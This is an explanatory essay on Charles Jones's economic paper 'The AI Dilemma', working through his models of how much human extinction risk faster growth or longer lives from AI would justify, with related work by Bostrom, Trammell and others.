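# Charles Jones's "The AI Dilemma": how much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

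## The question and how economists put a value on survival

"The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" is a paper by Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth. Jones asks when a society should keep developing AI and when it should stop. AI could make people far richer, because machines that produce new ideas would lift the limit that the number of human researchers now sets on growth. It could also kill everyone, and in his models "existential risk" means only the probability of that outcome. Jones suspects that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous.

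Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, even a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. At the faster rates that economists often assume, only small risks are worth taking, even if AI delivers infinite consumption. But if AI also makes people live much longer, risks of around one in four can be acceptable.

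### The paper and its author

Jones first did the calculations out of curiosity, and the answer surprised him, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). He lectured on the work at Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, on 26 May 2023 and had a preliminary draft by 12 September. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the working paper that November. The journal version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024 with almost the same abstract. The equations and figures credited to Jones here come from the November 2023 text. According to SIEPR, he cautions that his results neither predict what AI will do nor prescribe a policy.

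Jones now works for Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. According to the author note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Anthropic approached him once that article had reached proofs, and he has been on leave from Stanford and the NBER as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026. "The AI Dilemma" had been in print for a year and a half by then, so the job cannot have shaped it, though it may affect how people read his later work. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post story about economists who join AI companies, quotes the worry that the public loses trusted experts if the recruits cannot speak freely.

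### Expected utility and the social planner

Jones compares a richer world with human extinction using utility, a number economists use for how well off a person is. Flow utility, written u(c), is the wellbeing a person gets in one year from consuming c, the goods and services they use up that year. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero.

Expected utility extends the scale to gambles by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that life today gives a utility of 6 a year and that some technology would raise it to 8 if humanity survived. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, which is more than 6, so the gamble is worth taking. With a 30 percent chance, expected utility falls to 5.6 and the gamble is no longer worthwhile. The break-even risk is 25 percent, or 1 − 6/8. Because this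 risk depends on the ratio between the two utilities, much of the argument is about how much utility a large gain in consumption brings.

Jones imagines the decision being made by a social planner, who maximises the expected sum of everyone's utility. In reality, people in companies and governments make decisions about AI and have their own interests, but using a planner lets Jones study the trade-off separately from those interests. In the simplest version, N people each get utility u(c) every year forever. The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho), so later years count for less, and total welfare is N × u(c) / ρ. If humanity survives with probability S, expected welfare is S times that amount.

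A planner who adds up individuals in this way considers the certain death of one person in ten exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of death in both cases. Jones points this out and acknowledges that anyone who thinks extinction is worse would want more caution than his models recommend.

### What a year of life is worth

The planner still needs to know how large the loss from death is compared with the gain from consumption. The evidence comes from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers use roughly this value.

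Jones converts this into a yearly figure and compares it with consumption. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, and $10 million spread over 40 years is $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is around $40,000 per person a year. A year of life is therefore worth a little over 6 times a year's consumption, which Jones rounds to 6.

The first division is rough because it gives a year at age 79 the same weight as this year. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the same $10 million comes to about $433,000 per year of life, nearly 11 times consumption. A planner who used the higher figure would be less willing to gamble lives for extra consumption. The figure of 6 is therefore better read as a reasonable round number than as a measurement.

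The risks at issue here are also much larger than the ones people face in daily life, and a price learned from tiny risks may not hold for big ones. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which Jones points out is more than the country's yearly output per head. Jones uses the $10 million figure to fix the utility function at today's level of consumption, rather than simply multiplying it by a large probability. The shape of the function then determines how people value everything beyond that level. The difficulty is now in knowing the shape, because very little can be inferred about it from a single number from today's economy.

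Jones writes the value of a year of life as v(c) and defines it by a ratio:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The top line, u(c), is the utility of a year of life. Below it, u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, which gives the $250,000. Dividing again by c expresses those dollars as a multiple of yearly consumption, which gives the 6. If every dollar brought the same utility, and a life without consumption were worth nothing, v would equal 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person consumed in it. v is higher because the first dollars, which pay for food and shelter, add far more utility than the last ones, and the conversion to dollars uses the utility of the last ones.

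This ratio determines how much extra consumption the planner requires to accept a given risk. At v = 6, a person will accept a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life only if they get about 6 percent more consumption in that year.

### The utility function and its constant

For u(c) itself Jones uses a standard family with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), when γ is not 1

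u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Here log is the natural logarithm, and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how sharply the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Marginal utility in this family is c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1, a quarter as much if γ = 2 and an eighth as much if γ = 3. "Constant relative" means that γ is the same at every income, so rich and poor people judge a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption the same way.

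Many textbook versions omit the constant ū (u-bar) because it makes no difference in most problems. Someone choosing between saving and spending compares one level of consumption with another, and adding the same number to the utility of both doesn't change the choice. The constant matters when the comparison is between living and dying. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. If γ = 2 and there is no constant, utility is −1/c, which is negative however rich a person gets, so everyone would be better off dead. With log utility and no constant, if today's average consumption counts as 1, its utility is zero, and the average American would be indifferent between living and dying. Jones could have chosen any other number for death, but having chosen zero, he has to add enough to u(c) for life to be worth living.

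How much to add follows from the figure of 6. Put the CRRA formula into the definition of v(c) and the result is

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1 / (1 − γ),

or v(c) = ū + log c in the log case. Set today's average consumption at 1 and v at 6. For γ = 1 this gives ū = 6. For γ = 2 it gives ū − 1 = 6, so ū is 7, and for γ = 3 it gives ū − ½ = 6, so ū is 6.5. All three curves then agree about the average American today, with a flow utility of 6 and a year of life worth 6 years of consumption. They disagree about everyone richer.

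| γ | ū | v(c) | v today | v at twice today's consumption | v at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 | 6 + log c | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7c − 1 | 6 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 6 | 25.5 | 649.5 |

When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility, so economists call it bounded. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which approaches but never reaches 7 as consumption grows. An average American already has 6 units of utility out of a possible 7, or out of a possible 6.5 with γ = 3. Log utility has no upper limit, although it rises more and more slowly.

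### Why the value of life rises with income

The rows differ because of the ratio's denominator, u′(c) × c, which measures how much utility a given percentage rise in consumption adds. Under log utility this is constant, so 1 percent more consumption benefits a rich person as much as a poor one. The value of a year of life then rises only as fast as utility, which grows slowly. At γ = 2, the benefit of an extra 1 percent halves each time consumption doubles. The first doubling raises utility only from 6 to 6.5, but because the denominator halves, the value of a year of life roughly doubles, from 6 to 13. It keeps rising almost in proportion to consumption. People in this position are only slightly happier than before, but extra consumption adds so little to their utility that they would give up a great deal of consumption to stay alive.

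The curve is less trustworthy at lower levels of consumption. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and below that point life counts as worse than death in the formula. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the formula gives a utility of −43, which is not believable. In a note to one of his graphs, Jones mentions an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v should not fall below 1, since people would give up all their consumption to be alive to consume it. With γ = 2, v falls below 1 when consumption drops below about $11,400 a year. These problems matter little for the main argument, in which people start from American incomes and only get richer, but they are a reason to be careful about using the same curve to work out what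 people in poor countries would choose.

Jones builds on earlier work that includes Rosen's 1988 article on the value of changes in life expectancy. Hall and Jones (2007) uses similar reasoning to explain why health care takes a growing share of income. For a rich person, extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra goods, such as a third car. Jones (2016), *Life and Growth*, then applied the idea to dangerous technology. Because v is the value of life as a multiple of consumption, it rises when the dollar value of life grows faster than consumption. A society in that position may rationally choose safety over growth, and Jones showed that its best growth rate can be far below what is feasible, in some cases zero. AI is a harder case for that argument because it could bring much faster growth.

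More recent work by Jones casts some doubt on the curve. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses growth in the value of a statistical life to infer how much better off Americans have become. It estimates that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a stable log or CRRA function of consumption implies roughly a doubling. The estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. With a rate 4 percentage points higher, the same method shows lifetime utility falling by more than half. But their reason for distrusting the usual calculation applies directly to ū. In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich and died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then could not have helped him, but an antibiotic might have. They argue that utility has a ceiling when the set of goods is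 fixed, and that new goods are central to how it rises. If AI invents enough new goods, the 7 in the table may be too low a limit, and the case for caution that rests on it would be weaker than the calibration implies.

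## Higher consumption against the risk of extinction

In Jones's first model, society can switch an AI on and off. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ (delta) that everyone dies. Once society switches it off, consumption stays where it is and the danger ends. The planner chooses how many years, T, to leave it on.

### When to switch AI off

After T years of AI, consumption has grown from today's level, c₀, to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once. The planner then picks the T that maximises

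e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they have no effect on the best T. Setting the derivative to zero gives g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), and dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = g/δ.

One more year of AI adds g percent to consumption, but with probability δ it kills everyone, and each life lost is worth v(c) times that person's consumption. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth 6 times consumption today, which is less than 10, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, v rises, and when it reaches 10 the planner switches AI off. How long that takes depends on γ.

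| γ | Consumption when AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c. For v(c) to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. After forty years at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the probability of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

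The planner gains less from these gambles than a reader might infer from the table. Under log utility, a 67 percent chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, compared with 6 without AI. With γ = 2, expected utility rises only from 6 to about 6.08. The 33 percent risk under log utility is the risk at the best stopping date, but the planner would accept more. They would still choose 94 years of AI, with a 61 percent chance of extinction, over no AI at all.

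If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5 and the planner never switches AI on. A year of life today is worth 6 times consumption under every utility curve, and g/δ must exceed that for AI to start, so γ affects how long AI runs but not whether it starts. With 10 percent growth, the dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, so acceleration isn't always the better choice under log utility. The line also depends on the value of life. If people discount their future at 3 percent, a year of life is worth nearly 11 times consumption, so a g/δ of 10 is too low and the 1-in-3 result disappears.

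Log utility also has the odd implication that the planner accepts a higher total risk of extinction when AI's yearly risk is lower, because the planner runs AI for longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the planner runs AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50 percent. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, however small the yearly risk.

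### A single gamble

In the second model society either adopts AI for good or never does. All the danger comes at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever, and without AI it grows at the ordinary 2 percent. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest one-time risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

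Because growth now happens over time, the discount rate matters. Jones uses an effective rate of 2 percent, which combines impatience, births and deaths. The cutoffs here assume that AI makes people richer but does not help them live longer.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which today is 1 below its limit of 7. With 2 percent growth, this shortfall shrinks by 2 percent a year, and its discounted average over the whole future is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02), or one half. Average utility without AI is therefore 6.5. With 10 percent growth, the average shortfall is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one sixth, and average utility is 6.83. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9 percent.

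| γ | Average utility, 2% growth | Average utility, 10% growth | Upper limit on utility | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6.99 | 10.76 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.83 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility. The 35 percent in that row is the maximum acceptable risk, so it is not directly comparable to the 33 percent from the first model, which was the planner's preferred amount of risk.

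The figures may have changed before publication. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the journal article as finding a cutoff of "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3. That fits the 1.9 percent for γ = 3 but is less than half of the working paper's figure for γ = 2.

### Why infinite consumption adds so little

The last column of the table covers a singularity, which in this paper means that AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. With γ = 2, this raises utility from 6 to its limit of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/7, or one in seven. But ordinary growth would bring utility halfway to the limit on average, to 6.5, which lowers the cutoff to 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 percent.

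Going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption thus raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", which is close to true if γ is 2 or more.

A planner who gives more weight to the future would accept less risk for a singularity, because ordinary growth would eventually make people very rich too and such a planner does not mind waiting for it. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls to 3.1 percent.

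The result for γ = 1.01 is much harder to take seriously. The limit on utility is 106 in that case, and utility gets halfway there only when consumption is about 10³⁰ times today's. Nearly all of the benefit that justifies a 93 percent risk comes from consumption on a scale that has no physical meaning. With log utility (γ = 1) there is no limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones calls "unappealing".

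### How much growth AI might bring

Jones deliberately chose an optimistic growth rate for AI, 10 percent a year. US GDP per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years. Faster growth would require, among other things, that automation spread quickly throughout the economy and that people keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap.

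If growth is 5 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 5 and the planner in the first model never starts AI. The planner would start it only if the yearly risk were below 0.83 percent. In the one-time gamble, 5 percent growth lowers the cutoffs to about 17 percent for γ = 1.01, 3.2 percent for γ = 2 and 1.3 percent for γ = 3.

Jones has since become more cautious about the speed of growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links" will delay the large gains, because production consists of many interdependent tasks and those that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's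 article, reports one of the article's illustrative calculations, in which GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI took over all cognitive work, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. Spread over 20 years, that would add less than 1 percentage point to annual growth.

Many people in the AI industry expect far faster growth. Moll and Imas mention a forecast of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and one of 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Part of the disagreement is about when machines will take over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a weak-links paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in that paper's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent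 by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come earlier. With γ = 2, though, even 30 percent growth doesn't lead the planner to accept much more risk. At a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner stops after about five years, having accepted a total risk of just under 5 percent.

Weak links create two further problems for the stopping rule, which assumes that growth and risk stay constant while AI runs. If growth starts slowly and speeds up later, as it does in simulations that Jones presented in February 2026, the planner might sensibly accept a few bad years to reach the good ones, and the rule would stop AI too early. But Jones also argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward. Damage to one link can be very costly, so someone could use AI to do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology lab long before AI has automated the whole economy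 and produced most of the growth.

### How large the yearly risk might be

Most estimates of the risk from AI are totals rather than yearly rates. If a total risk P is spread evenly over n years, the yearly rate is −log(1 − P)/n. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Exactly 10 percent over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, close to the 1 percent Jones used. At a risk of 1.05 percent a year, a planner with log utility would run AI for 35 years if it brought 10 percent growth, accepting a total risk of 31 percent, but would not run it at all if it brought 5 percent growth.

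Other estimates are harder to convert to a yearly rate because they don't specify a period. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If the 20 percent covers ten years, the yearly rate is 2.2 percent, and no planner in Jones's first model would run AI even with 10 percent growth. If it covers 30 years, the rate is 0.74 percent, and all of them would run it at that growth rate. Some of the best-known figures also cover outcomes other than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" can include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and describes Amodei's 10 to 25 percent as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. These figures are too high to use as estimates of δ as Jones defines it.

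Hubinger's estimate doesn't fit a constant yearly rate very well either. He thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about a future superintelligence, so most of his 10 percent falls in a short period that hasn't begun yet. The one-time gamble fits that view better. In that model, 10 percent is well below the cutoff for near-log utility but above the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3, even if AI brings a singularity. Jones's 2025 slides mention an expert survey with a median of 5 percent, which is almost exactly the working paper's cutoff for γ = 2 with 10 percent growth. His own calibration in those slides is 1 percent in total over ten years, a gamble that a planner with γ = 2 would accept.

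### How quickly utility levels off

Jones offers no estimate of γ. He says that a large macroeconomics literature focuses on values of 1 and above, and he objects to log utility because it implies accepting almost any risk for infinite consumption. That is a reason to dislike the conclusion, but it isn't evidence about how people value consumption. Economists usually infer γ from decisions about saving, insurance and work, which involve fairly ordinary changes in income. Nobody has observed how people behave when their consumption rises 55-fold, so any value of γ is a guess for increases that large.

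The most permissive results hold only when γ is very close to 1. With γ = 1.5, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner in the first model runs AI for about 8 years and accepts a total risk of 8 percent, a quarter of the risk under log utility. The cutoff for the one-time gamble is about 10 percent. So even a γ halfway between log utility (γ = 1) and γ = 2 gives results much closer to the cautious ones.

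Trammell and Jones's argument that new goods raise the limit on utility is a more serious challenge to those results. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's paper for the effective altruism community, notes that a model could represent this effect by letting ū rise over time.

The effect could be large. Suppose that a singularity brought enough new goods to raise the limit from 7 to 10 in the γ = 2 case, and that nothing similar would happen without AI. The cutoff would rise from 7.1 percent to 1 − 6.5/10, or 35 percent, and caution would no longer follow from γ = 2 alone. But the second assumption overstates AI's contribution, since human researchers would keep inventing things without it. The size of the effect depends on how much sooner AI would bring the new goods, and whether some of them would never arrive otherwise. Neither can be determined from Jones's calibration, because it uses only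 the value of life at today's consumption with today's goods.

### If the economy keeps growing without AI

In the first model, growth stops when AI does, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden instead lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year whenever AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. With near-log utility, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the optimal period of running AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from about 31 percent to 14 percent. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs AI. The change matters less when AI brings much faster growth.

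The drop occurs partly because AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth beyond what people would have had without it, so the ratio of benefit to risk is 8 instead of 10. Extinction also destroys more, because humanity would lose a future in which people get steadily richer. With the second model's 2 percent effective discount rate, that future is worth 13 times the gain from a proportional rise in consumption if γ = 2, well above the ratio of 8. Under log utility it is worth 7 times that gain, so the planner starts AI but stops after only 10 years, with a total risk of about 10 percent. The 1-in-3 figure therefore depends on assuming both log utility and no growth without AI.

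### What Jones means by "optimal"

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up" and says the paper does not offer a sharp answer to whether society should shut AI down. The second model partly avoids the problem of made-up risks by giving cutoffs that readers can compare with their own estimates of the risk. These cutoffs still depend on assumptions about growth and utility, so they don't settle the question any more than the first model's results do.

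The 1-in-3 figure drew criticism in June 2026, when *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic* (Miotti, 2026) quoted the sentence in which Jones calls that gamble "optimal" under log utility. *«Приемлемая» 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* (Коваленко, 2026), a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, then presented a 33 percent chance of extinction as acceptable to Jones himself. In the paper, "optimal" means only that 40 years of AI gives the highest expected utility if utility is logarithmic, growth is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent. With γ = 2, the same calculation makes a 4 percent chance of extinction "optimal".

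## Longer lives against the risk of extinction

With γ at 2 or 3, faster growth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction, but Jones finds that longer lives can justify a much larger one, a result SIEPR quotes him calling "the surprise". An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. He therefore assumes that it halves the death rate, from 1 percent of people a year to 0.5 percent, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent for γ = 2, and from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent for γ = 3.

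### Why extra years count for more than extra consumption

Jones explains that lives saved and lives lost are "in the same units". With γ = 2, even infinite consumption adds only 1 to the utility of each year of life, while an extra year adds at least 6.

In Jones's first model, a person's chance of surviving T years of AI is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the ordinary death rate, so only the sum of the two risks matters. If AI brought a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction but cut the ordinary death rate by half a percentage point, everyone's chance of survival would stay the same, and any growth would be a gain with no added risk of death.

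The table separates the two benefits in the one-time gamble. For the "longer lives only" column, growth stays at 2 percent in Jones's formula.

| γ | Faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives justify an extinction risk of about one in four whatever the value of γ. The dispute over how quickly utility levels off therefore hardly matters here, although it largely determines the acceptable risk when AI only makes people richer.

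### Where the 25 percent comes from

The planner discounts the future at the effective rate ρ − b + m. Impatience (ρ) and deaths (m) reduce the weight of later years, while births (b) increase it because more people are then alive. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent, so the effective rate is 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent once AI halves the death rate. This raises the value of a constant flow of utility that lasts forever from 50 times its yearly amount (1/0.02) to 66.7 times (1/0.015).

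When γ is very high, people are so close to the limit on utility that growth adds almost nothing. The cutoff then depends only on the two discount rates:

δ* = 1 − (ρ − b + m_ai) / (ρ − b + m₀) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

So life expectancy doubles, but the discounted total rises by only a third. The value of the extra years depends heavily on ρ − b. Jones reports results for 1 percent and −0.45 percent, and the other two rows below come from his formulas.

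| ρ − b | Effective rate without AI | Effective rate with longer lives | Cutoff from longer lives, very high γ | Cutoff for a singularity without longer lives, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 3.5% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.5% | 25% | 7.1% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 4.8% |
| −0.45% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 91% | 3.1% |

If ρ − b is 3 percent, the 29 percent cutoff for γ = 2 with 10 percent growth drops to 18 percent, and the 26.5 percent cutoff for γ = 3 drops to 15 percent. Both are still several times the cutoffs from growth alone at these values of γ, but well below one in four.

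### The long-term future

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. If AI only raises consumption, the cutoff is lower for more patient people, and it falls to zero as the effective discount rate does. Jones compares this to the argument in the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* that no finite gain is worth even a small chance of losing an endless future.

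If AI also reduces mortality, the same patience makes the planner accept far more risk. When ρ − b is −0.45 percent, the future is worth about 182 times a year's utility without AI and 2,000 times with it. The planner would therefore accept a 91 percent chance of extinction to lower yearly mortality by half a percentage point.

That figure comes from a value very close to the point where the calculation breaks down. At −0.5 percent, the effective rate with AI would be zero, the value of the future would be infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones chose −0.45 percent to keep the totals finite.

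### Longer lives or more people

The 91 percent also depends on longer lives only because they make the population grow faster. Births and deaths enter the formula only through b − m, the population growth rate. Jones holds the birth rate constant as a share of the population, so when AI halves the death rate, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. An AI that instead raised the birth rate by half a percentage point, without lengthening lives, would give the same cutoffs. A planner who counts every additional person as a benefit would welcome the extra births, but many people would not risk extinction to have a larger population.

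The result depends partly on added people. Suppose births are 1 percent a year, which would balance deaths in the world without AI. If the planner counts only people alive today, the cutoff for very high γ falls from 25 to 17 percent in Jones's baseline and from 91 to 32 percent in the low-discounting case.

Jones anticipates the objection and offers a second example. N people are born each year, each lives for LE years, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Welfare is then

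W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. No additional people are born in this example, and the population doubles only because each generation lives longer. As Jones says, this shows that a large cutoff doesn't require endless population growth. But the 91 percent cutoff is much higher, and the difference comes from the growing population.

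### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) leaves out future generations, although his earlier papers helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. He compares developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without superintelligence.

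His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The cutoff is 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the cutoff would still be 33 percent. Discounting makes a large difference here too. At 3 percent a year, Bostrom's assumptions give a cutoff of about 44 percent instead of 97.

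### How long to wait

A cutoff for launching now or never doesn't settle when to launch. If safety research is reducing the risk, waiting could save more lives than it costs. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a yearly death rate m₀ of 2.5 percent before the launch and m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful one, while the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate r. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

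(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

At that point, another year of safety research prevents no more expected deaths than the year's delay causes.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
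| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, an error that a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted.

The death rate in this model exaggerates the harm of waiting. A constant 2.5 percent a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom says 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, with risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk reaches about 6 percent instead of 19. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, but still much closer to a decade than to 8 months.

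Bostrom then changes other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3 percent. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises again to 8.4 if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. In most of his scenarios the best plan is therefore to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the planner does better by deciding whether to launch or wait based on the results than by fixing a date in advance.

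The best launch date differs between people. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so Bostrom expects them to favour an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, if policymakers do so, also favours an earlier date.

### What the extra years are worth

Apart from discounting, Jones gives a person's 150th year the same value as their 50th. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. That is the gamble at the 50 percent cutoff in Jones's fixed-births example, so the example implies more willingness to risk one's own life than most people seem to have.

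Studies in health economics support a milder version of this reluctance. Bostrom draws on them for a curve in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, which lowers the break-even risk for doubling a life from 50 percent to 40 percent. The 25 percent cutoff in Jones's baseline would also drop, to 14 percent, if the added years were worth half as much as ordinary ones, perhaps because people spent them in poor health.

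Some people believe that a life is complete after about 70 years and that further years add little. If so, longer lives would justify much less risk, and young people would have more to lose from an early launch than old people. Bostrom suspects that this view mostly reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today, which advanced medicine might remove. He also cites a 1998 study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value being alive, but it concerns months at the end of an ordinary life, so it is weak evidence of how anyone would value a second century.

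### Medical progress without the dangerous AI

All these cutoffs are based on the assumption that the whole fall in mortality comes from the dangerous AI. Jones mentions that AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and medical images, but those examples partly undercut the assumption, because people are getting these benefits without a superintelligence.

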